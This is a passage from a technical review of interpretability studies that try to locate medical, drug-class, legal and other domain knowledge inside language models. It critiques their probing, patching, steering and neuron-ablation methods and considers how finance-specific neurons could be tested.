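To test whether the models use this information, the researchers asked for the category as a multiple-choice letter and added the category's direction to the residual stream at the final token. They chose the best layer and strength on half of the notes and tested them on the other half. The probability of the correct letter rose by four to eight percentage points in the Qwen models and by less than two in the Gemma models. In two of the Gemma models, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Random directions of the same length had a much smaller effect in Qwen. The Brain Scan's steering tests did not include this comparison.

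In Qwen, steering worked best at 60% to 85% of the model's depth. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the effect at those depths was more than ten times as large as at other depths where the category was about equally readable. In Gemma, steering worked best in the first quarter of the network, but the effects were small. Most of the Gemma autoencoders also stopped giving usable values before the last layers.

Barez and colleagues point out that for probes and steering, localisation usually means finding the layer where the method works best. By that definition, a probe would place Qwen's knowledge of disease categories in nearly every layer, while steering would place it in the later layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that steering works best in the layers that determine how the model expresses its answer. If so, the layers where their steering worked best are weak evidence of where the model learned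 to associate a set of symptoms with a disease.

### Drug classes and the input embedding

The discharge summaries often name the disease, so it is unclear how much a layer adds to what the words already provide. The problem is extreme in a study of drug classes, *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). Khwaja, Chen and colleagues asked models which of two compounds belonged to a class, such as vasoconstrictors, which narrow blood vessels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 90% of the time, and OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical version of Llama, 92%.

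For patching, Khwaja and colleagues changed the class in the question so that the other compound became correct, for example by replacing "vasoconstrictor agents" with "bronchoconstrictor agents". Patching the residual stream at the class name had an effect in the first ten of 32 layers. The effect was strongest in the middle of the name, whereas Meng and colleagues had found the strongest effect for facts at the last token of the subject. Khwaja and colleagues speculate that the model handles drug classes through a different mechanism.

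The result may have a simpler explanation. In the paper's example, both class names end in "agents". Copying the vector for "agents" from one prompt to the other changes nothing until attention has moved information into it from the tokens that differ, so early patches can work only at those differing tokens. Patching all of them before the first layer amounts to typing the other class into the question, which would restore the answer even if the early layers stored no pharmacology.

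Patching MLP block outputs is more informative because it leaves the wrong word's embedding in place. Patching single blocks had little effect, so the researchers patched windows of about ten layers. Patching early windows at the class name restored up to 0.76 of the difference on average, compared with 0.80 at the final token of the prompt. This is good evidence that early MLP blocks help process the class name, but a ten-layer window covers almost a third of the model.

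The researchers also trained probes to distinguish drugs that activate a type of adrenaline receptor from drugs that block it, and stimulants of the nervous system from depressants. Before the first layer, probes on single tokens reached accuracies of only 0.52 to 0.64, while probes on the sum of the vectors of all the tokens in the class name reached 1.00. They conclude that the meaning is spread over several tokens and is already present in the input embedding.

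However, each probe's data contained only two class names, repeated in hundreds of prompts. Before the first layer, a Llama token's vector depends only on the token, so the sum of a name's token vectors is the same every time the name appears. The probe only had to separate two fixed points, which it could do just as well for "red umbrella" and "blue umbrella". The opposing names also share most of their tokens. This would explain the poor results for single tokens, because a shared token can't show which name it came from.

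Separability is too weak a criterion for storage, because any two phrases in a model's vocabulary can be separated. A more useful definition would require the model to supply something missing from the prompt. For example, the prompt contains the phrase "adrenergic alpha-agonists", but not the fact that a particular compound is one of them. A stricter test would train the probe on the names of some compounds and test it on others. Even then, the probe could score well at the embedding because related drugs often have similar spellings, so the evidence for a later layer would be its improvement over the embedding. Financial vocabulary needs the same check, because a probe that separates "call option" from "put option" may have learned only that "call" and "put" are different words.

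### Gender and race in patient descriptions

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, studied how a model associates diseases with gender when the prompt doesn't specify the patient's gender. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model, to describe a typical patient with a given disease. When the disease was multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients it described were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the figures were 98% and 64%.

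To locate this association, they took the output of an MLP block at the word "Male" in "The patient is Male" and copied it to one token of the request at a time. They measured the effect as

(p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the original probability of "Male" and p* is the probability after the patch. The effect was concentrated at the last token of the disease's name in layer 18. An exact copy wasn't strong enough to change the generated descriptions, but after the researchers doubled it, every patient was a man. The text remained about as fluent as before.

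The activation at "prostate" in "prostate cancer" worked the same way, although that prompt doesn't mention men. Patching it into sentences about nurses and secretaries at five times the normal strength also changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 cases. The model therefore seems to use a similar signal for gender whether it reads the word "male" or infers the gender from a disease.

Race was harder to change. Patches had effects in layer 4 and in layers 18 to 20, but patching any single layer worked less well than it had for gender, even with scaling. Patching 11 neighbouring layers together worked better, which suggests the information is more dispersed. In the published version, Ahsan and colleagues extend the finding on gender to three open models.

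Because the patch had to be amplified, the experiment is closer to steering than to ordinary patching, and it doesn't show that OLMo originally retrieved the association between multiple sclerosis and women at layer 18. Removing the block's normal output at the disease name, without inserting anything, would test that. If the share of women then fell towards the real share, this would show that the association depends on that block.

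### A GPT-2 model trained on epilepsy research

In *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning*, Bahador (2025) trained GPT-2 further on 9,958 abstracts, mostly about epilepsy, and used patching to compare the model's knowledge of definitions with its knowledge of associations between concepts. Bahador describes the work as a proof of concept and concludes that definitions are localised and associations are distributed. The detailed results come from two questions, about what an abbreviation for abnormal electrical discharges in the brain stands for and what those discharges are associated with.

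For the definition, patching the final output layer restored 100% of the model's preference for the right answer, as it would for any question.

The figures for the association contain errors. Bahador reports that patching the first MLP layer recovered 56%, but the formula in the paper gives

(0.43 + 0.34) / (0.76 + 0.34) = 0.70

The paper reports that a second patch, to what it calls a convolutional layer, recovered only 13.6% of the preference. The patch actually recovered about 86%, and 13.6% is the share it failed to recover. GPT-2 has no convolutional layers in the usual sense. A common software version uses the name "Conv1D" for ordinary weight matrices, and the dimensions in the paper match the input matrix of an MLP block. With the recovery figure corrected, both patches restored most of the preference, so the study provides no evidence that associations are more distributed than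 definitions.

### When several methods agree

Marinescu and colleagues ran four methods because nobody knows the correct map in advance. They argue that methods with different assumptions are unlikely to point to the same wrong layers. This is right if the methods don't share a bias, but several of them can favour early layers for reasons unrelated to medicine.

Layer removal is the clearest case, because removing an early layer gives every later layer an unfamiliar input. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B one at a time. Removing one of the first few layers cut accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on a common-sense test and by up to 80 on a task of looking up a value by its key. Removing a later layer usually made little difference to either score. *Component Ablation for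 Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Falcon-H1, which combines attention with a second mechanism for moving information between tokens. Switching off the second mechanism in the first third of the layers reduced the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 0.568 to 0.255, which is about what guessing would give. Switching it off in the last third reduced the score only to 0.538.

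Patching has a related bias, because patching the differing words in early layers is close to rewriting the prompt. If removal and patching both point to the first few layers, the result may reflect the model's need to process the question before it can answer. The maps of Qwen and GPT-OSS show that this bias doesn't always dominate, but it makes Llama's early ranges for age, symptoms and diseases less convincing than ranges in the middle of the network.

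The scoring method can also change which layers appear important. When Song and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed answers on MMLU, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. But removing middle and late layers also substantially reduced performance when the model had to write its answer. The medical maps use both kinds of scoring, with written answers for the removal test and the probability of an expected answer for saliency and patching.

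Removing one layer may not be a sensitive way to locate facts. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) reports that the most damaging single-layer removal lowered scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, by only 10% to 30%, compared with 60% to 80% on mathematics. This pattern would appear if several layers helped to retrieve each fact, or if the model stored facts more than once.

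The medical maps would benefit most from a second set of prompts on an unrelated subject, such as geography, with the same sentence structure and similar difficulty. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the second half of Llama probably stores other kinds of knowledge, but they tested only medical prompts. If geography produced the same map, the early and middle layers would be where Llama handles short factual questions in general. A map of financial knowledge would need the same comparison, and only layers where finance scored higher than geography might hold something specific to finance.

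## Switching neurons off to see whether a domain has its own

Even a reliable layer map doesn't show which of a layer's thousands of neurons matter for a subject, or whether other subjects depend on the same ones. Researchers test this by ranking the neurons for one subject, switching off those at the top and measuring what the model can still do. Two studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, report that all seven of their models have neurons specific to single tasks, including legal ones. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, report that languages have their own neurons but academic subjects don't.

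Switching off neurons can easily lower a model's score in a domain, but the drop alone is weak evidence that the domain has its own neurons. In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025), setting the most active 1% of neurons to zero cut performance on medical questions by 20%, and setting 5% to zero cut it by 62.6%. But the neurons most active on medical questions may also be the most active on any text, in which case removing them would harm every subject. Both 2026 studies therefore include random neurons and other subjects for comparison.

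### Neurons that legal questions depend on

Onami and colleagues used three legal benchmarks: LexEval on Chinese law, a LexGLUE task on US court decisions, and LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions in English and German. Four other benchmarks covered school mathematics (GSM8K), medicine (MedQA), physical common sense (PIQA) and translation (WMT19).

They ranked neurons by an attribution score, an estimate of how much a neuron contributes to the right answer:

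score(i) = hᵢ · ∂P/∂hᵢ

Here hᵢ is the neuron's activation and P is the probability of the right answer. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and P rises by 0.03 for each unit of activation. The score is 0.06, so switching the neuron off should lower P by about six percentage points. Like the saliency scores in the medical maps, this estimate uses the slope at a single point, so calculating it for a million units takes little compute, but it can be inaccurate.

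For each task, the researchers averaged each neuron's scores over a set of training questions, set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero and tested the model on other questions. They used "neuron" more broadly than most studies do, also scoring the attention units that produce queries, keys and values. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, and these keys are unrelated to the keys of an MLP block. The totals are also consistent with counting each gated MLP neuron twice, once for each vector that reads from the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 0.5% came to 5,570 units.

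The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the legal benchmarks.

| Model | LexGLUE, intact | LexGLUE, top units off | LexGLUE, random units off | LEXam, intact | LEXam, top units off | LEXam, random units off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67.8 | 0.2 | 65.0 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8 | 0.2 | 71.0 | 24.0 | 4.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.3 | 7.2 | 62.6 | 39.8 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
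| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.8 | 1.4 | 37.4 | 18.2 | 1.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.0 | 15.0 | 46.6 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 48.8 | 4.2 | 60.8 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.4 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 9.8 |

Switching off the units ranked highest for a task brought most scores on that task close to zero. Onami and colleagues also tested each altered model on the other six tasks to see whether the effect was specific to that task. The two Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B mostly kept their performance on the other tasks. In the two Qwen models, performance collapsed on nearly every task, regardless of which task was used to rank the units.

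The researchers suspected that some units matter for every task, so they looked for units in the top 0.5% for all seven. Llama-3.1-8B had 2,055 and Qwen3-8B had 316, while random selection would produce almost none. When they left these shared units on and switched off the rest of a task's list, the damage in all seven models fell mainly on that task. In Qwen3-8B, leaving on about 6% of the list was enough to protect the other tasks, which is good evidence that a small group of units supports many tasks.

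GPT-OSS-20B had no shared units, but this is hard to interpret. It is a mixture-of-experts model, with several alternative MLP blocks in each layer, and the count of about 261,000 units is too low to cover all of them.

In five of the models, the three legal lists overlapped with each other more than most other pairs of lists did. In the two Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B, switching off the units for one legal benchmark also tended to lower scores on the other two, though Onami and colleagues call this tendency weak. They suggest that these models have legal components that work across jurisdictions.

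### Losing the law or losing the answer

Many of the scores are too low for a loss of legal knowledge to explain. The LexGLUE task offers five options, so a model that had lost all its legal knowledge but still picked an option would get about 20% right. Six of the seven models scored below 8%. They had probably stopped giving answers that the scoring could recognise, but Onami and colleagues do not report how many answers were valid.

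Some of the intact models seem to have had the same problem. PIQA offers two options, but Gemma-4-E4B got only 0.76% of the questions right with nothing switched off. Random removal then raised some scores by large amounts. Qwen3-8B's LEXam score rose from 14.2% to 43.6% after it lost 5,529 random units, although removing units can't add knowledge of Swiss law. Across the seven models and seven tasks, random removal raised the score by more than ten points in 13 of 49 cases. It also cut Llama's LEXam score from 35.0% to 9.8%, so the paper's claim that random removal leaves performance almost unchanged doesn't hold for this benchmark.

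Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found the cause of a similar rise. They switched off the neurons that contributed most on medical text in an older Qwen model, and its score on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, rose from 14.6% to as much as 46.4%. The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions. With those neurons off, it mostly answered "yes" or "no", which are more often correct. A model that always answered "yes" would score 55.2%. Zhou and colleagues excluded the result from their evidence. The unexplained rises on LEXam and LexGLUE should also be checked for a shift in which answers the model gives.

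The attribution score may favour units that control the form of the answer. Because P is only the probability of the right answer, a unit that makes the model reply with an option letter instead of a sentence will raise P on questions about any subject. Leaving the shared units on only partly solves this problem, because a unit that handles the layout or language of a single benchmark would stay on that benchmark's list and look specific to its subject.

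Format could also explain some of the overlap between the legal lists. All three legal benchmarks are multiple-choice, and so are MedQA and PIQA. In four models, the legal lists overlapped substantially with the lists for those two tasks.

Onami and colleagues switched off the top 0.5% of neurons because task-specific neurons showed most clearly at that cut-off, so the specificity they report is partly a result of that choice. Switching off the top 1% brought performance on nearly every task close to zero.

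The selected units were in different places in different models. In the Gemma models, they were mostly in the MLP blocks of the middle layers, as Meng and colleagues had found for facts. In Llama and Olmo, they were concentrated in attention queries and keys in the first two-thirds of the network. In the Qwen models, they were in every layer. Onami and colleagues suggest that the middle layers matter most for short factual prompts and that long legal or medical questions involve other parts. However, all seven models received the same questions, so input length can't explain the differences between them. In Llama, the lists for four of the tasks moved towards the middle MLP blocks once the shared units were removed, so some of the concentration in attention came from general-purpose units.

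### Measuring a subject's share of a neuron's activity

Armstrong and colleagues chose neurons by how unevenly they respond to different domains. They measured each neuron's average activity on each domain, ignoring whether the activation was positive or negative, and calculated the domain's share of the total:

share(d) = M_d / (M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄)

M_d is a neuron's average activity on domain d, and its share for that domain is M_d divided by the sum of its averages on all four domains. A neuron that responds equally to the four domains has a share of 25% for each. If its average activity is 0.9 on one domain and 0.3 on each of the others, its share for the first is 0.9/1.8, or 50%. Armstrong and colleagues counted a neuron as strongly selective if its share for one domain was above 60%. If its activity on the other three domains were equal, it would have to be more than 4.5 times as active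 on that domain as on each of the others.

They applied this to Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. The academic domains were quantitative subjects, biomedical subjects, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. None of the 939,008 MLP neurons in the three models had a share above 60%. The 99th percentile was at most 38.8%. A neuron with that share is about 1.9 times as active on one subject group as on the average of the other three.

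For a second set of domains (English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code), 0.65% to 1.14% of each model's neurons passed.

The researchers then switched off the 2% of neurons with the highest share for each domain, after setting aside the 0.1% that were most active overall. They arranged the results in a damage matrix. Each row stands for the domain whose neurons are off, and each column for a domain on which the model is tested. An entry is

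damage = loss with the selected neurons off − loss with equally many random neurons off

The diagonal entries show the damage to each domain from switching off its own neurons. If every domain had separate neurons, these entries would be large and all the others would be close to zero.

In the matrices for languages and code, damage on the diagonal averaged between 1.82 and 3.37 nats, a logarithmic measure of how much worse the model predicts text. Damage elsewhere averaged within 0.06 of zero. The most extreme case was Mistral-7B. Without its Chinese neurons, its loss on Chinese text was 8.58 nats higher than after random removal, so the typical probability of the right next token was about 5,300 times lower. Its loss on English text rose by only 0.013 nats.

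Switching off the neurons linked to an academic subject lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 0.121 to 0.181, apparently 12 to 18 percentage points, and on other subjects by an average of 0.031 to 0.076. A probe could identify a question's subject from the activations more than 85% of the time, but Armstrong and colleagues found no separate group of neurons on which the subject depends.

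The researchers attribute the difference to the training text. Chinese and English share few tokens, so learning from Chinese text mostly changes weights that English doesn't use. Questions about biology and physics share their grammar and much of their vocabulary, so learning from either changes many of the same weights. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training a model on a different mix of text.

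### What the subject test could miss

The damage matrices show more subject specialisation than the paper suggests. It reports that own-subject damage is at most 2.4 times the damage to other subjects, which would already be a sign of some specialisation. But its other figures imply a higher ratio. In one model, damage to other subjects averaged 0.031, and own-subject damage averaged at least 0.121 in every model, so the ratio in that model must be at least 3.9. The paper also describes the damage from removing subject neurons as indistinguishable from that of random removal, which is hard to reconcile with a loss at least 12 points greater than random removal causes.

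The subject groups are also very broad. Law, economics, history and philosophy are all in one group, so a neuron that responded only to economics would be inactive on most of the questions in its own group. Averaging over tokens dilutes the signal further. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.1 on ordinary words in every subject and 3 on financial terms, which make up one in a hundred tokens in the humanities and social science questions and never occur elsewhere. Its average activity in that group is

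0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 3 = 0.129

and its share is 0.129/(0.129 + 0.3), or 30%. A neuron that responds to nothing but financial terms would therefore fall far short of 60%. A neuron that responds to Chinese characters passes easily because nearly every token of a Chinese text activates it.

The lists of neurons for different subjects barely overlapped, largely because of the selection rule. Each neuron's shares add up to 100%, so a neuron with a high share for one subject must have lower shares for the others.

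Even the clean matrices for languages and code depend on which columns the researchers included. Armstrong and colleagues also tested the models on 150 GSM8K math problems, which are written in English. Switching off the code neurons lowered the scores by 16 to 24 points more than random removal did. Switching off the English neurons had a clear effect only in Llama-3.2-3B, where it lowered the score by 13 points. The "code" neurons therefore also contribute to mathematics, which a matrix without a mathematics column would not show.

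The largest model had 7 billion parameters. Switching off a language's own neurons damaged that language more in the larger models, so bigger models might also separate subjects better, but the three models come from different families and so differ in more than size. Armstrong and colleagues list the model sizes, the broad groups and selecting neurons by their activity among the study's limitations.

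### How both results can be right

The two studies selected neurons by different properties. An attribution score measures how strongly an answer depends on a neuron, and a share measures how unevenly the neuron is active across domains. A neuron could be equally active on law and medicine but affect only the legal answers, because of what later layers do with its output. It would have a high attribution score for law but a share of 25%. Another neuron could be active only on legal text and barely affect the answer. Nobody has yet compared both rankings on the same model and questions, which would show how often such cases occur.

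The two studies also treated question format differently. In a pilot experiment, Armstrong and colleagues found that activations at the end of a multiple-choice prompt grouped by the letter the model was about to choose rather than by subject, so they removed the answer options before measuring activity. Onami and colleagues scored neurons on the answer itself, so their lists could include neurons that help produce the letter.

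Zhou and colleagues measured how much format matters. In six mixture-of-experts models, they ranked neurons by the size of each one's contribution to its layer's output. Lists from two samples of the same kind of text, in the same format, shared 61% to 67% of their neurons on average. When the subject stayed the same but the format changed from multiple-choice questions to ordinary text, the overlap fell to 35%. The two medical lists still overlapped more than any other pair of different lists in five of the six models, so subject also had an effect. A study that uses one benchmark for each subject cannot separate the effects of subject and format.

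Zhou and colleagues also switched off the top 10% of neurons for each domain, one domain at a time. Scores on programming tests and GSM8K fell to almost zero in every model, whereas switching off a random 10% lowered scores by at most 16 points. But the researchers tested each altered model only on the domain whose neurons they had switched off, so those neurons may be just as necessary for other subjects.

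The last difference is in how finely each study divided its material. Onami and colleagues compared single benchmarks, each with its own style, and Armstrong and colleagues compared groups of many subjects. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, went down to single questions. They used 552 multiple-choice questions from six high-school subjects and calculated attribution scores in Llama-2-7B by the method of Dai and colleagues. Then they reduced the score of any neuron that appeared on the lists for many questions:

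final score(i) = attribution(i) · log(N / (nᵢ + 1))

N is the number of questions and nᵢ is the number of lists that include the neuron. With 552 questions, the attribution score is multiplied by 4.0 for a neuron on nine lists and by 0.7 for one on 275 lists. The researchers also dropped neurons on more than 30% of the lists. Some of these common neurons promoted the letters "B" or "C", and others promoted punctuation or month names, so attribution scores on multiple-choice questions pick up neurons related to the form of the answer.

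About 13 neurons per question remained. Switching them off changed the probability of the right answer 5.6 times as much as it did for questions from unrelated subjects. Without the two corrections, the ratio was 1.0, so the neurons affected unrelated questions just as much. In a parallel test with questions in six languages, the corrected method reached a ratio of 36. The lists for different subjects shared 35% to 49% of their neurons, while those for different languages shared 2% to 13%. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that languages are much easier to separate than subjects.

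Chen, Dejl and Toni measured the ratio of 5.6 on the same questions they had used to select the neurons, so it is not evidence that biology or physics has its own neurons. They would have had to test other questions from the same subject. They also describe visible regions for each subject on a heatmap of layers against neuron numbers. The concentration of selected neurons in layers 15 to 18 and around layer 30 of 32 is meaningful, but the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons of an MLP block, along with their weights, would leave the model working exactly as before, so neighbouring numbers don't indicate that two neurons are close together.

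### Shared abilities and single facts

If subjects are hard to separate, abilities such as calculating might be a more natural unit to look for. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Capability Localization* that researchers can localise abilities but not individual facts.

Their first argument against localising facts is that rewording a fact changes which neurons are identified. They wrote each of 1,000 facts in five ways and looked for the knowledge neurons for each wording in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Different wordings of the same fact shared only 37.3% of their neurons on average (the paper's introduction gives 27.5%). If the neurons stored the fact, the wording should matter much less. Dai and colleagues had already kept only neurons that recur across wordings, so the low overlap mainly shows that this filtering is necessary.

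Huang and colleagues also repeated the ablation with a random baseline. Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer for 72.4% of the facts, while setting random neurons to zero lowered it for 82.6%. These percentages count how often the probability fell but not by how much, so the higher figure for random neurons doesn't necessarily count against the method. Random neurons could lower most probabilities slightly while the selected neurons lower fewer of them by a lot. Dai and colleagues had instead reported the average size of the effect.

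To find the neurons behind an ability, Huang and colleagues averaged attribution scores over a whole dataset and kept the neurons with extreme values. They split GSM8K in half and ran the search on each half in Llama-2-7B. The two resulting sets, each about 0.14% of the MLP neurons, overlapped by 96%. This isn't directly comparable to the 37% overlap for single facts, because an average over hundreds of questions is far more stable than a score from one sentence. The high overlap also doesn't show that the neurons are specific to the ability, since neurons that matter for all text would turn up in both halves too.

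The tests on other datasets point to neurons of this general kind. Erasing the neurons found on GSM8K, a mathematics dataset, lowered the score for judging whether film reviews are positive by 37 points, about as much as erasing neurons found on an emotion dataset, which lowered it by 36. The effect on mathematics could not be measured because the intact model got none of the GSM8K problems right. Neurons found on programming data showed some separation, as erasing them lowered the film-review score by only 2.6 points. But erasing them did twice as much damage to the emotion task as to programming.

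The results support Onami and colleagues' finding that some neurons serve many tasks, but they are weak evidence that a particular ability has its own neurons.

### What a test for finance would need

None of these studies isolates finance. Onami and colleagues had no financial benchmark, and Armstrong and colleagues grouped economics with law and history. Zhou and colleagues collected accounting and law questions but left both out of their comparison of domains.

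Most financial text is in ordinary English or another major language, so the reasoning of Armstrong and colleagues about other subjects suggests that finance should share most of its neurons with them. An ablation based on a finance exam could also remove neurons for arithmetic or for choosing an option letter. The CEO ablations in OPT models had a related problem, because the neurons selected for stock tickers mattered about as much for naming chief executives.

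A damage matrix for finance would therefore need columns for closely related subjects, such as accounting, contract law and plain arithmetic, and for a distant one such as geography. It would also need at least two question formats and a count of the answers that remained valid after each ablation.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, offer a better way to select the neurons. They wrote pairs of prompts like those used for activation patching, then scored each neuron by

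score(i) = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) · ∂D/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ and zᵢ′ are the neuron's activations on the two prompts, and D is again the difference between the scores of the two answers. A neuron that only makes the model answer in the right form is about equally active on both prompts, so its score is close to zero. For the ablation, they replaced each selected activation with its value from the other prompt. They avoided relying on zeros because a neuron's activation may rarely or never be zero in normal use, and setting it to zero can make later layers fail for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function.

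The study covered 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Switching off the top 0.1% of neurons for one task lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9% on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5%. These results are among the clearest signs in any of the studies that domains have separate neurons, and they come from much larger models than those of Armstrong and colleagues. Shared wording may explain part of the effect in some domains. For example, seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks used the same prompt template. But the prompts alone are unlikely to explain the effect, because the smaller GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, did not show the same separation between kinds of reasoning.

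The domains in this study were language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Finance would probably draw on several of them. Working out a gross margin is formal reasoning, while predicting how investors will react to a profit warning is closer to social reasoning. If large models are organised by these domains, a search for "finance neurons" would find a mixture of neurons that are also used for other subjects.

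Han and colleagues' method could test this with pairs such as "The company repaid a loan, so its debt" and "The company took out a loan, so its debt", where the answers are "fell" and "rose". Pairs about calculations, definitions and facts about companies would each give a list of neurons. The results would suggest that finance has its own neurons if these lists overlapped more with each other than with lists from matching pairs about medicine or geography, and if switching off the neurons in one list harmed the other financial tasks more than the medical or geographical ones.

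## What specialist training changes inside a model

Researchers can also look for where a model holds knowledge of a domain by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning, or further training, on that domain. If finance had its own neurons or layers, fine-tuning on financial text should change those parts most, or at least change how much the answers depend on them. A fair comparison also needs a version fine-tuned for equally long on something else, because a change that any fine-tuning would cause can otherwise look specific to the domain. Three comparisons from 2025 and 2026 lack such a version, and they cover medicine, mathematics, code and general instructions, not finance.

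### A medical model that did worse on medical terms

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Darin Keng and Zhewei Sun, September 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text, using two tests built from health records. In the first, the model picks the definition of a medical term from five similar options. In the second, it decides whether a word is jargon that a layperson would probably not understand.

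The medical version scored lower on both tests. It chose the right definition 74.1% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the general model, a gap within the margin of error. It scored 53.1% at identifying jargon, compared with 58.8% for the general model, where guessing would give 50%.

The models disagreed on 565 items in the jargon test. In 563 of them, UltraMedical labelled the word as jargon, including words such as "tablet" and "addiction", and the general model did not. A lower threshold for answering "yes" would produce this one-sided pattern even if both models ranked the words in the same order, so UltraMedical's lower score is weak evidence that medical training damaged its knowledge of vocabulary.

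To see what had changed inside the model, Keng and Sun split each answer into the direct contributions of 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP blocks, much as Golgoon and colleagues had done with GPT-2 Small. They then scored each part as if it answered the questions alone. On definitions, the same four parts, in layers 17, 26, 29 and 31, scored highest in both models. The weighted correlation between the two models' full rankings was 0.72 on definitions and 0.59 on identifying jargon.

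Removing the 20 best parts, about 2% of the total, reduced accuracy on definitions to the 20% expected from guessing. Removing random parts lowered it much more gradually. Using the list of parts from the other model instead of the same one made little difference. However, as in the legal ablations, some of these parts may only help the model choose an option letter.

Keng and Sun conclude that fine-tuning put more weight on existing parts without reorganising the model's knowledge. They tested the weighting by learning a multiplier for each part's contribution while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In UltraMedical, the multipliers for one head in layer 30 and the MLP block in layer 29 fell almost to zero, and the score on identifying jargon rose to 56.1%. In the general model, the same multipliers fell only to 0.39 and 0.27, and the score dropped by a point. Both parts were among the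 best at choosing medical definitions, so parts that helped with that task were causing errors in identifying jargon.

The evidence that fine-tuning reorganised nothing is weaker. The researchers note that direct contributions leave out indirect effects. Fine-tuning also starts from existing weights, so some similarity between the rankings is inevitable. Comparison with a version of Llama fine-tuned on legal text would show whether 0.72 is high or low.

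Some of the parts are not specific to medicine. One head in layer 20 identified materials science jargon with 76.9% accuracy, compared with 73.9% for the whole general model. The same head scored only 56.2% on medical jargon and 50.5% on ordinary yes-or-no questions.

### Mathematics and code in higher layers

Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) reached a different conclusion in *L2-LoRA*. They compared Llama-2-7B with versions fine-tuned on mathematics (MetaMath-7B) and code (CodeLlama-7B). They used causal tracing but added noise to randomly chosen tokens, whereas Meng and colleagues had added it to the subject of a fact. They summed the recovered probability over every token of the correct answer and expressed each layer's average effect as a share of the total.

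The largest shares were in the lower layers of the original model but higher up in the fine-tuned models. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning moves task knowledge to higher layers.

A layer's share of the total effect can change, though, even when its own effect does not. Suppose restoring activations has a total effect of 4 in the lower half of a model and 2 in the upper half, so the lower half's share is 67%. If fine-tuning raises the upper half's effect to 8 and leaves the lower half's unchanged, the lower half's share falls to 33%. The original model is also a poor baseline for mathematics. Huang and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B solved none of their GSM8K problems, so its trace may mostly reflect how well it predicts the wording of a solution.

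Another experiment in the paper makes it harder to read the shift as a map of where training stores knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics with LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + B·A

B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W₀. The corrections to the attention weights had little relation to the causal-tracing pattern, and some of the large ones were in the lower layers. Training had therefore substantially changed layers that the knowledge had supposedly left.

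The researchers also tried training only the two lowest layers. Accuracy on AddSub, a set of simple arithmetic problems, stayed at 3.3%, and the MMLU score fell from 44.0% to 40.4%. When they trained only the two highest layers, AddSub accuracy rose to 13.4% and the MMLU score barely changed. These results are useful for choosing which layers to train, as Ahad and colleagues did for financial tasks. They are weaker evidence of where knowledge sits, because changing an early layer affects every layer after it, whatever the subject.

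The paper's own method, L2-LoRA, penalises changes to the lower layers to protect general knowledge. After training on common-sense questions, an older Llama model scored 28.3% on MMLU with this method and 23.1% with ordinary LoRA. But the model had scored only 29.8% before training, and guessing gives 25%, so there was little measurable knowledge to protect. The paper does not test an equal penalty on all layers, which might have worked just as well.

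The medical and mathematical results come from different models and measures, but they may describe the same kind of change. The two parts that UltraMedical relied on too heavily are near the top of a 32-layer network. If fine-tuning strengthens late parts like these, causal tracing would show a larger share in the higher layers even if no knowledge had moved. Applying both measures to UltraMedical and MetaMath would test this.

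### Facts before and after post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether it also changes where a model keeps its facts. They gave models statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and asked whether each was true. Then they replaced the activations, one layer and token at a time, with those from a true statement that differed only in its subject.

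Du and colleagues compared maps of where Llama-3.1-8B stores facts before and after post-training. The maps had correlations of at least 0.98 on seven sets of statements, including one set of facts from data used to fine-tune a version of the model. The researchers conclude that post-training has little influence on where models store facts.

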